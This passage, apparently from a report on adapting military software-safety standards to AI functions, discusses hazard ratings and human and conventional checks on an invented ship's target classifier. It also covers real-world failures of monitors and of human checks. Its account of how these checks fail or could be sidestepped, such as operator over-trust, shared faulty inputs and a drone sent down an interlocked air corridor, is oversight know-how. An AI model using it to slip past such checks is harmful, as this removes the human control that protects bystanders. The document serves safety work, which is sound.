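| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
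| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function does not affect safety | Not applicable |

### Where code analysis stops helping

Only index 1 requires analysis of the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam, citing the joint guide, take this to include modified condition/decision coverage or an equivalent. The measure requires tests which show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose one of the invented ship's old rules labelled a track hostile if it was fast, low and heading for the ship. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

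| Test | Fast | Low | Heading for ship | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hostile |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Not hostile |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Not hostile |
| D | Yes | Yes | No | Not hostile |

If a programmer had forgotten the height condition, test C would produce a hostile label and reveal the mistake. The tests are informative because an engineer can check each condition in the code against the specification.

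The network's code has few such decisions, and no single weight holds what the network has learned about height. The same code with random weights could reach much the same coverage while producing useless labels.

Code analysis is still useful for the software around the network. The joint guide's questions for the highest level of rigour include whether corrupted data can lead to wrong decisions, whether parts of the program running at the same time can interfere with each other, and whether modules fit together. For example, the code that passes tracks to the network could put one aircraft's height in another's record, and a reviewer could find that error. Questions about the decision itself, such as whether the logic is accurate and as simple as it can be, lose most of their meaning.

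Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a team could probably never complete the full set of index 1 tasks for an AI function. The standard leaves two options. If the tasks remain incomplete, the programme manager can prepare a formal assessment and ask the service's acquisition chief to accept a high risk. The programme can instead tailor the tasks, which the joint guide allows if the buyer and developer both approve and the programme justifies the changes. The lack of a suitable code check does not by itself rule out a release, though a review board may still object.

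Tailoring requires a replacement for the code check. *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, the slides for the Navy study by Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), compares an AI function to a person with a critical job. Both need the right training, and in both cases the employer has to state the required probability of success. This suggests examining the training data and measuring performance. In 2022 Nagy set out fourteen level-of-rigour tasks for AI across five stages, and many of the tasks concern evidence from the contractor.

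The difficulty also remains at Index 2, which requires analysis of the design but not the code. Much of a network's design lies in the data and the training process, so a team could read only the diagram of the network's layers and claim to have finished the task without examining what determines the labels.

### The Navy's robot study

Nagy and Sivapragasam's team adapted realistic designs from naval research for a mock robot programme, which they called a sandbox, to find out which parts of the safety process fail with AI. In the programme, two identical robots travel part of the way on pickup trucks and walk the rest to deliver hazardous packages to one person. They follow satellite-navigation waypoints until they near the recipient. An image-recognition network then takes over the steering and searches for the recipient's side profile. Its developers trained it on synthetic profiles against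 synthetic backgrounds.

Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The robots must also arrive together, because the recipient will not wait for the second package, and the late robot might give it to someone else. A separate mission planner chooses the robots and routes using several simpler learned methods. The team could trace each of the scenario's hazards, in recognition, timing and planning, from the mission down to an algorithm.

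The team found no gap in how functional hazard analysis identifies safety-significant functions. Severity, control category and criticality index were the same whether or not a function used AI, because all three depend on what the function does. The gap was in the rigour tasks that followed. These findings are useful evidence that a programme doesn't need a new way to find hazards, but they come from one fictional system whose analysts knew the design well. When the paper was published, the team had analysed the designs of the AI functions but was still building them.

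Nagy and Sivapragasam made six recommendations. The first is to give every safety-significant function that may use AI an "AI Type" score based on two criteria:

1. Its developers build the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated data, rather than from an equation that accurately describes the physics.
2. Its developers build the algorithm from a sample of the cases it could meet, rather than from all of them.

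A score of 1 or more makes the function an AI Type that needs special analysis. The team then records which algorithm the developers will use. If it is a deep network, which the paper defines as a network with three or more layers, the team also records whether there is enough training data and whether the developers considered an older, simpler method.

The second recommendation is to check that the function needs AI. This includes asking whether developers could split the cases into groups that ordinary code can handle. On the invented ship, the old rules did worst on light aircraft and helicopters, so the engineers might use the network only for those and keep the rules for everything else. But the ship would have to recognise a light aircraft or helicopter before choosing a labeller, and errors in that choice would need their own analysis.

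Under the third recommendation, the team documents whether a person or conventional technology can check the AI function, which is the first step towards reducing its autonomy. If neither can, the team records the function's weaknesses and expected success rate, the source of the training data, and whether outsiders will review the data and the success rate.

The fourth recommendation concerns the subsystem hazard analysis, a more detailed study of each part of the system. Engineers can describe an AI function's hazards in much the same table they use for other functions. The team demonstrated this on the mission planner's statistical classifier, which used 17 attributes to choose between five classes. They picked a simple method so that its complexity would not distract from the table. The last two recommendations add questions about corrupted inputs and training data.

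### Testing the AI Type score

The score is quick to apply and doesn't require an agreed definition of AI, but it covers a lot of ordinary engineering. Suppose the invented ship's engineers had fitted a straight line to the results of 40 test firings to predict a missile's flight time from its range. The line scores 1 because the 40 firings are a sample of all possible firings, even though just two numbers define it and anyone can plot it. Nagy and Sivapragasam themselves call a regression line the most basic machine-learning algorithm, and ask why anyone would use one if every possible point were already known.

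Even the ship's old rules might qualify. If a programmer picked the speed threshold after looking at recorded tracks, the rule depends on a sample. A strict team could end up giving special treatment to half the software on the ship.

The reason is that the score tests whether a function has to generalise beyond the cases its developers used, not whether an engineer can read the result. The straight line and the network both generalise, but only with the line can an engineer see what it will predict at an untested range and judge whether that makes sense. A practical fix is to keep the score as a first filter and then ask whether an engineer can inspect the finished function and predict its output. Functions that fail this second test need the replacement rigour tasks most.

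### The Army's wider analysis

The Army's aviation and missile safety office is less satisfied with existing hazard analysis. Mutuel warns that current methods may not suit the flexible and uncertain ways soldiers will use some AI systems. The office had begun to revise its software safety regulation to cover AI, from the criteria for severity and control authority to the assessment of defects.

Mutuel recommends supplementing the usual analyses with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe decisions as well as failed parts. A team first defines the losses it wants to prevent, then maps who and what controls the system. It then identifies how each control action could be unsafe and works out why that might happen. An action can be unsafe because the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or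 stops it too soon.

On the invented ship, one control action is the operator's approval of an engagement. Approving an attack on a neutral aircraft is unsafe, and so is approving one before the friend-or-foe reply arrives. The team looking for causes might find that the network gave a wrong label, the identification equipment was faulty and the crew had just received a warning of an attack. The analysis can include training and doctrine, so it would cover more of what went wrong aboard the *Gettysburg* than a table of software failures would.

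Mutuel reports that applying STPA to future Army helicopters and the systems around them revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases for several disciplines. The briefing does not compare these results with what a conventional analysis would have found, and it presents STPA as only part of the solution. Success also depends on a skilled and varied team. The Navy's finding can still be correct, since it concerned whether a function matters to safety. The Army is also trying to find out how people, equipment and tactics could combine to make a function dangerous.

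The Army applies its findings through materiel release. In *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, Schumeg (2022) explains that this decision depends on whether the equipment is safe, suitable and supportable. The safety evidence includes a formal acceptance of mishap risk and a confirmation from the Army's evaluators. Suitability covers reliability and performance in operational settings, while supportability includes training and software maintenance. A hypothetical network that passed its safety tests could therefore still fail to qualify for release if there were no plan to retrain the crew. Schumeg writes that the Army needs to define or adapt the level of rigour and the criticality index for AI, among other things, which agrees with the Navy's diagnosis.

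By October 2023 the same Army centre had taken part in a workshop on level of rigour and was helping to lead an Army working group on AI safety. Schumeg and Werner (2023), in *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, also describe a safety score from a research project. It weights a classifier's two kinds of correct answer and two kinds of error separately, with weights chosen for each application. Separate weights could help the invented ship's team, because the severity table puts a neutral aircraft labelled hostile and a missile labelled neutral in the same category. But someone would have to choose and defend the weights, and the score could be high even if the classifier did poorly on helicopters.

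### Choosing which failures to analyse first

The number of possible failures soon exceeds what a team can study. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, list 31 root causes of AI failure, from mislabelled training data and overconfident operators to hacking. They multiply these by "at least 15" weapon functions to get at least 465 combinations, though their table of functions has only 13 entries, which gives 403. Either way, an analyst who spent half a day on each combination would need most of a year.

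Neither total is a count of real hazards, because many weapon functions use no AI and some causes will not apply to some functions. Simple multiplication also leaves out hazards that need two causes at once, such as a wrong label and an operator who trusts it.

The hypothetical upgrade replaces only target identification, which reduces the list to 31 combinations. The team could start with causes that lead to a catastrophic outcome and that the listed changes make more likely. A lack of rare examples in the training data could affect the identification of helicopters. Labels may arrive later, which could leave the operator too little time to respond. The operator is also more likely to over-rely on the labels if the console no longer gives a reason for each one.

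However, a team that looks only at the function that uses AI can miss problems elsewhere. Nagy and Miller describe a ship that downloads an update for a weapon over a poor connection. The download stops several times, the check for a complete file goes wrong, and the crew mistakenly believes the update arrived intact. Maintenance involves no AI in this example, but it could still put a damaged model into the weapon. The invented ship's team should therefore add every function that supplies, loads or uses the network, even if it runs on ordinary code.

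The Army's acquisition office is building a toolkit, the AI Layered Defense Framework, to help programme managers assess such risks themselves. The U.S. Army's *The Calculus of Caution* argues for using the fewest protections that bring the risk down to a reasonable level, since each one complicates development and deployment. This approach makes sense for choosing among protections of similar value, but is less helpful for deciding which failures to investigate, because the team doesn't yet know how large the risks are.

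### Rating the invented classifier before and after

The invented upgrade appears to change nothing that affects the index, because the worst outcome is still catastrophic and an operator still approves each engagement. Before copying the old rating, the team would have to check that the operator can still catch a wrong label.

Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds for a full check, which means looking at the friend-or-foe reply and calling the aircraft by radio. With the old rules, the label appears 45 seconds before the operator has to decide. The operator has time to spare and two sources of information that the rules did not use, so the old function belongs in category 3. The table compares it with three versions of the upgrade.

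| Invented case | Time left after the label | Separate information | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 45 seconds | Friend-or-foe reply and radio | 3 | 2 |
| Network with the same timing and inputs | 45 seconds | Friend-or-foe reply and radio | 3 | 2 |
| Network with later labels | 15 seconds | The same, but too little time to use it | 2 | 1 |
| Network that also uses the friend-or-foe reply | 45 seconds | Radio only | 2 | 1 |

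When the label appears later, the operator has less time than the check requires. This matches the standard's description of category 2, in which the time available does not exceed the time needed for an adequate response. The operator can still press the refuse button, but without knowing whether the label is wrong.

The last case is less clear-cut. If the network uses the friend-or-foe reply, a faulty reply can mislead both the network and the operator, so the operator's check of the reply is no longer independent. The radio call is then the only independent safeguard left, but category 3 requires several for safety-critical information. A contractor might argue that the operator's experience is another safeguard, and the team should ask for evidence of this, particularly because the new console no longer displays a reason for each label.

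These differences matter because a move from index 2 to index 1 adds a code analysis that cannot usefully be completed for a network. If the tasks remain incomplete, the programme must record the risk as high instead of serious, and the decision passes to the service's acquisition chief. Nagy and Miller point out that involving a person can lower a function's criticality and so remove the need for a code check. This gives a programme a reason to overstate its operator's independence.

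This concern extends beyond the invented ships. In September 2026, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Each weapon still needs its own rating, because the time available for verification varies between weapons.

The invented ship's team can gather its own evidence by testing experienced operators in a simulator. The team would mix wrong labels with correct ones and record how many of the wrong ones the operators reject and how long they take. Some runs should include a faulty identification system and several tracks at once. If the operators catch wrong labels only when they have a single track and working equipment, the team should put the network in category 2.

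## Limiting what the AI function can do alone

When a programme cannot complete the code analysis for a network, it can limit what the network can do without a check. This is the Navy researchers' main answer to the gap in the standard. Nagy and Miller note that involving a person lowers the function's criticality and removes the need for the code analysis. But the network keeps the same weights and makes the same errors, and the programme has to analyse it less, so the lower rating is justified only if something else catches those errors.

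### Four ways to reduce the network's authority

A programme can leave the AI out, require a human decision, add a conventional safeguard or narrow the conditions in which the crew may use the function. One kind of safeguard is an interlock, which blocks an action unless a stated condition holds. Another is a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks an AI function during operation and can block or replace its output. The table shows how each option applies to the invented ship.

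| Option | On the invented ship | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no AI | Keep the hand-written rules | No improvement in labelling | The old rules cannot cope with a new kind of threat |
| Add a human decision | An operator approves each engagement after a 20-second check | Time, staff and training | The operator approves a wrong label or refuses a right one |
| Add an interlock or monitor | Block engagement of any aircraft that sends a valid friend-or-foe reply | Extra equipment and testing; some justified engagements blocked | The safeguard breaks without anyone noticing, or shares a faulty input with the network |
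| Narrow the conditions | Use the network only in open ocean, away from air routes | Less use; the crew must learn two ways of working | Conditions change, or the crew uses the network outside them |

The ship could keep the old rules as an interlock and propose an engagement only when both the rules and the network label a track hostile. This would put fewer neutral aircraft in danger, but the ship would not propose engaging a missile if either of them labelled it neutral. If each missed 1% of missiles, the pair would miss between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they missed the same ones.

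Narrowing the conditions doesn't change what the network is allowed to do inside the permitted area. It helps because the ship meets fewer neutral aircraft there, so the network has fewer chances to mislabel one. The crew still has to notice when the ship leaves the area and switch back to the old rules.

### Interdependence analysis

Nagy and Miller use interdependence analysis, a table-based method for designing teams of people and machines, to look for places where a person could help. The analyst breaks a job into tasks and lists the capacities each task needs, such as recognising a face. For each capacity, the analyst names a performer and any team members who could support the performer, then rates each of them by colour. In the performer's column, green means the performer can do the task, yellow means it is less than perfectly reliable, orange means it has some capacity but not enough,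 and red means it has none.

The colours are subjective, as Nagy and Miller acknowledge, but choosing them makes the analyst think about each interaction. The table also shows how many ways there are to succeed. A task that only one performer can do is a single point of failure, and one such task may be enough for a safety reviewer to stop the programme.

The analyst then applies three tests to each pair of performer and supporter. Observability means that the person can see what the machine is doing, and predictability that the person can anticipate what it will do next. Directability means that the person can change what it does. In the Navy's mock programme of package-delivery robots, the user's screen displayed each robot's location and state, predicted its route, and had buttons for approving robots and routes. Nagy and Miller list seven functions of this screen that reduce the robots'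 autonomy:

| | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Take manual control of direction, speed and obstacle avoidance |
| 2 | See what the system is doing and change who receives the package |
| 3 | Cancel a delivery |
| 4 | Check the recipient visually |
| 5 | Abort the operation |
| 6 | Change the likelihood of success required when choosing a recipient and delivery approach |
| 7 | Switch recognition or navigation from machine learning to a traditional method |

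When a robot's image-recognition network picks out the recipient, for example, the user can check the identity (function 4) or take over (function 1). Nagy and Miller warn that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, and the programme may then have to accept the risk. They also want the screen to suit the algorithm. The mission planner used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate missing data, so its screen could show the user which data was missing and how the algorithm had filled the gap. Nagy and Miller call a user's final approval "meaningless" if the user lacks that kind of knowledge.

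Nagy and Miller reason that people can view and correct the output of one of the planner's algorithms, so an evaluator could rate its criticality as relatively low. This argument is limited because it doesn't establish how often users would actually intervene. Most of the seven functions help only someone who has already noticed a problem. Nagy and Miller say that interdependence analysis does not completely solve the problem of evaluating learned components, but they value it for finding missing connections between people and algorithms early. They suggest that the Navy's weapon-safety office could require it before certification.

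The invented ship's operator would do poorly on the same tests.

| Test | Question | Answer for the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Can the operator see the basis for a label? | Partly: the console displays a score but no reason |
| Predictability | Can the operator anticipate which aircraft the network will mislabel? | No: the operator learned the old rules' mistakes |
| Directability | Can the operator correct a wrong label? | Partly: the operator can refuse an engagement but cannot change a label |

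The team could improve all three answers without changing the network by showing operators the main reasons for a label, training them on the network's known errors and letting them relabel a track.

### Why supervisors miss errors

Kroll and Berzins object that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. Automation lets fewer people control more of a system's behaviour. Each person becomes more important to safety but knows less about what the system is doing and gets less practice doing the work by hand. When something goes wrong, the supervisor may take the blame without having had a real chance to prevent it.

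Over-trust, or complacency, develops because watching a system that nearly always works is monotonous. Kroll and Berzins compare a complacent operator to a security guard watching camera feeds who comes to assume nothing is happening. Drivers who use advanced assistance systems can lose track of the road in the same way, and are unprepared when they have to take back control. Kroll and Berzins think good design can reduce complacency, but reject the claim that human oversight is enough to control a system.

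Mode confusion occurs when people misunderstand what state a machine is in. In 2009, a failed airspeed sensor on Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disengage and removed the software limit on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The pilot kept pulling the nose up. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles, so it could sound again when the pilot correctly began to lower the nose. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* tried to slow down without realising that the controls for the two propellers were no longer linked. The ship turned into the path of a tanker, and ten people died. Both crews were trained and experienced. According to Kroll and Berzins, training can still reduce mode confusion but does less to reduce complacency.

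People also start to ignore alarms when too many are false. Before a fatal train collision in Washington in 2009, an alarm warned dispatchers of a faulty track circuit that could not detect a stopped train. The dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week, or roughly 48 an hour. A monitor that interrupted the invented ship's operator at that rate would probably make the operator's checks worse.

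Kroll and Berzins would therefore have a safety team check whether people can notice a system failure, override a particular decision and stop its effect in time. On the invented ship, the refuse button only gives people a way to override a decision.

### A better network and a worse result

The old rules label 0.3% of neutral tracks hostile, which is 60 in 20,000. Suppose experienced operators catch 90% of these errors, so that six wrong engagements go ahead. Suppose the new network mislabels only 0.1% of neutral tracks, or 20 in 20,000. If the operators come to trust it and catch only half its errors, ten wrong engagements go ahead.

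| Invented figures | Neutral tracks labelled hostile | Errors operators catch | Wrong engagements approved | Per 20,000 neutral tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 0.3% | 90% | 0.03% | 6 |
| Network, equally alert operators | 0.1% | 90% | 0.01% | 2 |
| Network, trusting operators | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 10 |

The network makes a third as many errors, yet the ship shoots at more neutral aircraft. The rate of wrong engagements is the network's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the operators miss. To match the old system's rate of 0.03 with a network error rate of 0.1, the operators can miss no more than 30% of the network's errors (0.03 divided by 0.1), so they must catch at least 70%.

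Trust is only one reason the catch rate might fall. The network might correct the old rules' obvious mistakes and leave only those that would also fool a person. In that case, operators who were as careful as before would catch a smaller share of the mistakes, and telling them to be more vigilant would help little.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot used conventional software, so these losses are evidence about supervision rather than machine learning. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of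 the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile by the board's figures. At that ratio, a system that labelled 0.1% of friendly aircraft hostile would produce four false labels for each real missile. In a heavy missile attack, almost every hostile label could be correct, so crews who had trained for such an attack would have learned to approve labels that they should have questioned over Iraq.

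The first loss was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification criteria covered many such missiles worldwide, but the inquiry board thought they should have been tailored to the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

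The friend-or-foe system should have worked as an interlock, because a valid encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's equipment had passed a ground check but then failed, probably from a power loss that the cockpit did not indicate. The aircrew therefore did not know to follow the procedure for a failed system. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited its crew's view of the surrounding air traffic. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended a friend-or-foe check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

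US investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The human check therefore failed even though it had operated as the Army designed it.

On 2 April, a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified its air-defence headquarters, which also wrongly designated the track a missile. This account comes from a US Central Command summary in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduced. A second opinion adds little protection if it relies on the same track data as the first.

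The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. Without that fix, operators with more control might only have taken longer to reach the same decision, because their information would still have been unreliable.

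### Measuring how people check military AI

Few researchers have measured how military personnel respond to wrong advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice was correct, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and how much testing or training the adviser had supposedly had.

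In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but an exaggerated test report could weaken the human check.

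If the invented ship's operators missed errors at the cadets' rate, the network's wrong engagements would fall to about 0.008% of neutral tracks. At the public's rate, the figure would be about 0.018%, still below the old system's 0.03%. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that operators would miss half the errors.

But the experiment tested independence under easier conditions than the ship's operator would face. Participants made their own judgment before seeing any advice, whereas the operator sees the network's label first. About half the advice was wrong, which may have kept people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more over-trust errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The participants were also not on watch or responsible for anyone's life. The experiment also could not measure what people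 do when a system fails to warn them, which is the danger when the network labels a missile neutral.

Human checks can also introduce errors, because people sometimes reject correct advice. Cadets did not follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, although some may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

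Other experiments also suggest that people do not always defer to machines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, describes one in which participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance on AI and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no over-reliance used experts on tasks that resembled their normal work.

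Recent incidents are more worrying, though harder to interpret. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating thinks the analyst probably trusted the AI too much, but acknowledges that the report does not explain how the analyst used it. Keating also cites reporting that Israeli personnel acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that recommended targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think some of the early reporting on Lavender was probably wrong, and attribute its use to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, training individual operators to be more sceptical would not have solved the problem.

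Better explanations may help. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study in which "explainable AI" features reduced people's aversion to algorithms and prompted more thoughtful evaluation of their recommendations. Kahn and colleagues caution that simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust. The ship's engineers would have to test a new console display with operators rather than assume that more information makes operators safer.

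### The X-62A's conventional safeguards

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight controls, including learned ones. Its main safeguard is a set of "safety trips" that date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Current reports that the Air Force left this system unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to run machine-learning models in 2022. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that every flight test had remained "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

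The arrangement allowed rapid changes to the experimental software. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the AI, but it provides little evidence of how reliably a pilot would have caught a failure.

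Testers learn more about a safeguard by trying to defeat it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer monitor that gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. In September 2024 tests of this monitor, the X-62A passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. A human was flying, so the tests did not cover a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies a related monitor to a neural network, but only in simulation.

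These safeguards reduce performance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a safety study of a neural-network controller, explains that the aircraft's test system limits experiments to a narrower range of flight conditions than an ordinary F-16 can use. Backup manoeuvres, such as turning away from a forbidden area, are also conservative. A combat pilot might lose an advantage each time the monitor intervened.

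Learned control has since been extended to other tasks and aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents on the X-62A flew 27 intercepts over eight flights in 2026 using an infrared sensor. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force and the research agency DARPA are also testing other F-16s that can fly under AI control with a person supervising.

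The X-62A's approach works because engineers can write down the limits and check them without the learned controller, for example by using an altimeter to tell whether the aircraft is too low. The invented ship has no instrument that measures whether an aircraft is hostile. Its engineers could still write interlocks for parts of the problem, such as one that blocks engagements of slow aircraft inside a published civil air corridor, but an enemy who learned of that rule could send a slow drone down the corridor.

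The ship also has no fallback equivalent to the F-16's ordinary handling. Disengaging the network and holding fire protects a neutral aircraft, but during a missile attack it could get the crew killed. A monitor for the ship would need a different response to each danger, such as blocking an engagement in the first case and sounding an alarm in the second.

### When a second check justifies a lower rating

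Reducing autonomy is a good response to the missing code analysis when the second check is independent of the network and the programme has measured how well that check works. To be independent, an operator needs information that the network did not supply, enough time to use it, and a view of the alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) warns of systems that filter out competing possibilities and leave a commander to approve the only target shown. On the invented ship, the console could keep every track visible and prompt the operator for a judgement before showing the network's label, if time allows.

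Whether the upgrade is an improvement can depend on whether its safeguards catch errors independently of each other. Suppose the network makes 20 errors on 20,000 neutral tracks and the operators catch half of them. The engineers then add an interlock that can stop 60% of the errors, or 12 of the 20. If the interlock is equally likely to stop an error whether or not the operators would have caught it, four wrong engagements remain, compared with six under the old system. But if it stops all ten errors that the operators already catch and only two others, eight remain, which is worse than the old system.

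Schumeg and Werner describe an Army approach that compares the error rates of operators and AI on the same tasks and measures how soldiers' trust changes with the AI's reliability. The trust measurement is particularly useful for an upgrade that is more accurate than the function it replaces.

In the invented ship's simulator trial, the planted errors should be rare and spread over long watches, because operators who saw wrong labels half the time would soon learn to expect mistakes. The planted errors should also resemble the network's real ones, so many should involve light aircraft and helicopters. The team should also count the real missiles that operators refuse to engage, because operators could catch every wrong label by refusing every engagement.

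Before the trial, the team and its reviewers could agree that the operators must catch at least 70% of the network's errors, the break-even figure. If they caught fewer, the upgrade would have made the ship more dangerous to neutral aircraft, however accurate the network was. The team would then have to improve the check or keep the old rules.

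## Asking the contractor for evidence about training data

A programme can examine a network's training data only as far as the contract allows. If the invented ship's engineers want to know why the network mislabels a helicopter, they need the tracks it learned from, the labels people gave those tracks and the right to use both. Unless the programme orders these before work starts, the contractor might not keep the data, or might charge heavily for the data and rights later.

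Training data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied" in a model, as Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write in *Practical guidance*. A buyer therefore needs access to the data to check what the contractor trained the network to do.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the contract limits how far anyone can verify training data and its labels. Data that the government owns is straightforward to verify, but a contractor may treat its own data, especially synthetic data, as intellectual property and refuse to share it. Testers then need longer and more extensive trials. Verification is easier for an upgrade because the fielded system can supply recordings. The Navy could give the invented ship's contractor recorded tracks and keep ownership of them.

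### What to order

A contract data requirements list specifies the documents and data that a contractor must deliver. Programmes that buy software often use it to order a software development plan. Nagy found that the contents of these plans vary widely, and that several attempts to standardise them had failed because they were too inflexible. He therefore proposed a separate AI Development Plan. Other clauses determine what the government may do with the material once it is delivered, such as whether a rival contractor may use it to retrain the network.

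Official guidance gives buyers little help with the details. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards recorded that in 2021 NOSSA, the Navy's weapon-safety office, still listed contract language for AI as an open question. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two fictional programmes, a targeting aid that used machine learning and a conventional flight planner, through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They rated the rules' support for managing the targeting aid's data as "partial". The rules would prompt a programme to protect its data and negotiate rights, but they set no specific requirements for the data's origin, the quality of its labels or its readiness for retraining. Lugo and Davis were judging the documents, so their rating does not show how real programmes coped.

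### What earlier buyers failed to secure

GAO's April 2026 review examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including four Pentagon acquisitions, and 44 related contracts and agreements. GAO did not choose the sample to represent all federal purchases, but the cases show what can go wrong when a buyer leaves something out.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but did not obtain certain data rights, so it could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners. For another tool, FEMA used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and found that the terms did not let it require testing after the award. If the invented ship's programme made either mistake, it might be unable to show the network's labels to an outside evaluator, or to make the contractor retest the network after a change.

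Maven, which identifies potential targets in imagery for people to assess, is closer to the invented upgrade. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials later found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries. They put more specific requirements and data terms into later contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. Officials held a two-day meeting on data rights but still wanted more training on the clauses afterwards.

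Licence fees can also make an upgrade unaffordable after the technical work succeeds. The Army rejected proposals for targeting software on its XM-30 combat vehicle that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for licences alone. A programme that agreed the licence price only after installing the software would find it harder to refuse.

Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. The programme for the invented ship may therefore need to find a data specialist before it writes its list of deliverables.

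FEMA staff found that the damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to make errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document these limitations for other users. GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons, and all four agreed to start.

### The AI Development Plan

Nagy's plan consists of five documents. The table gives the main question for each and an example of a weak answer from the contractor for the invented ship.

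| Document | Main question | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Justification Report | Why does this function need AI, and why this much autonomy? | "A network is more accurate", with no comparison against the old rules |
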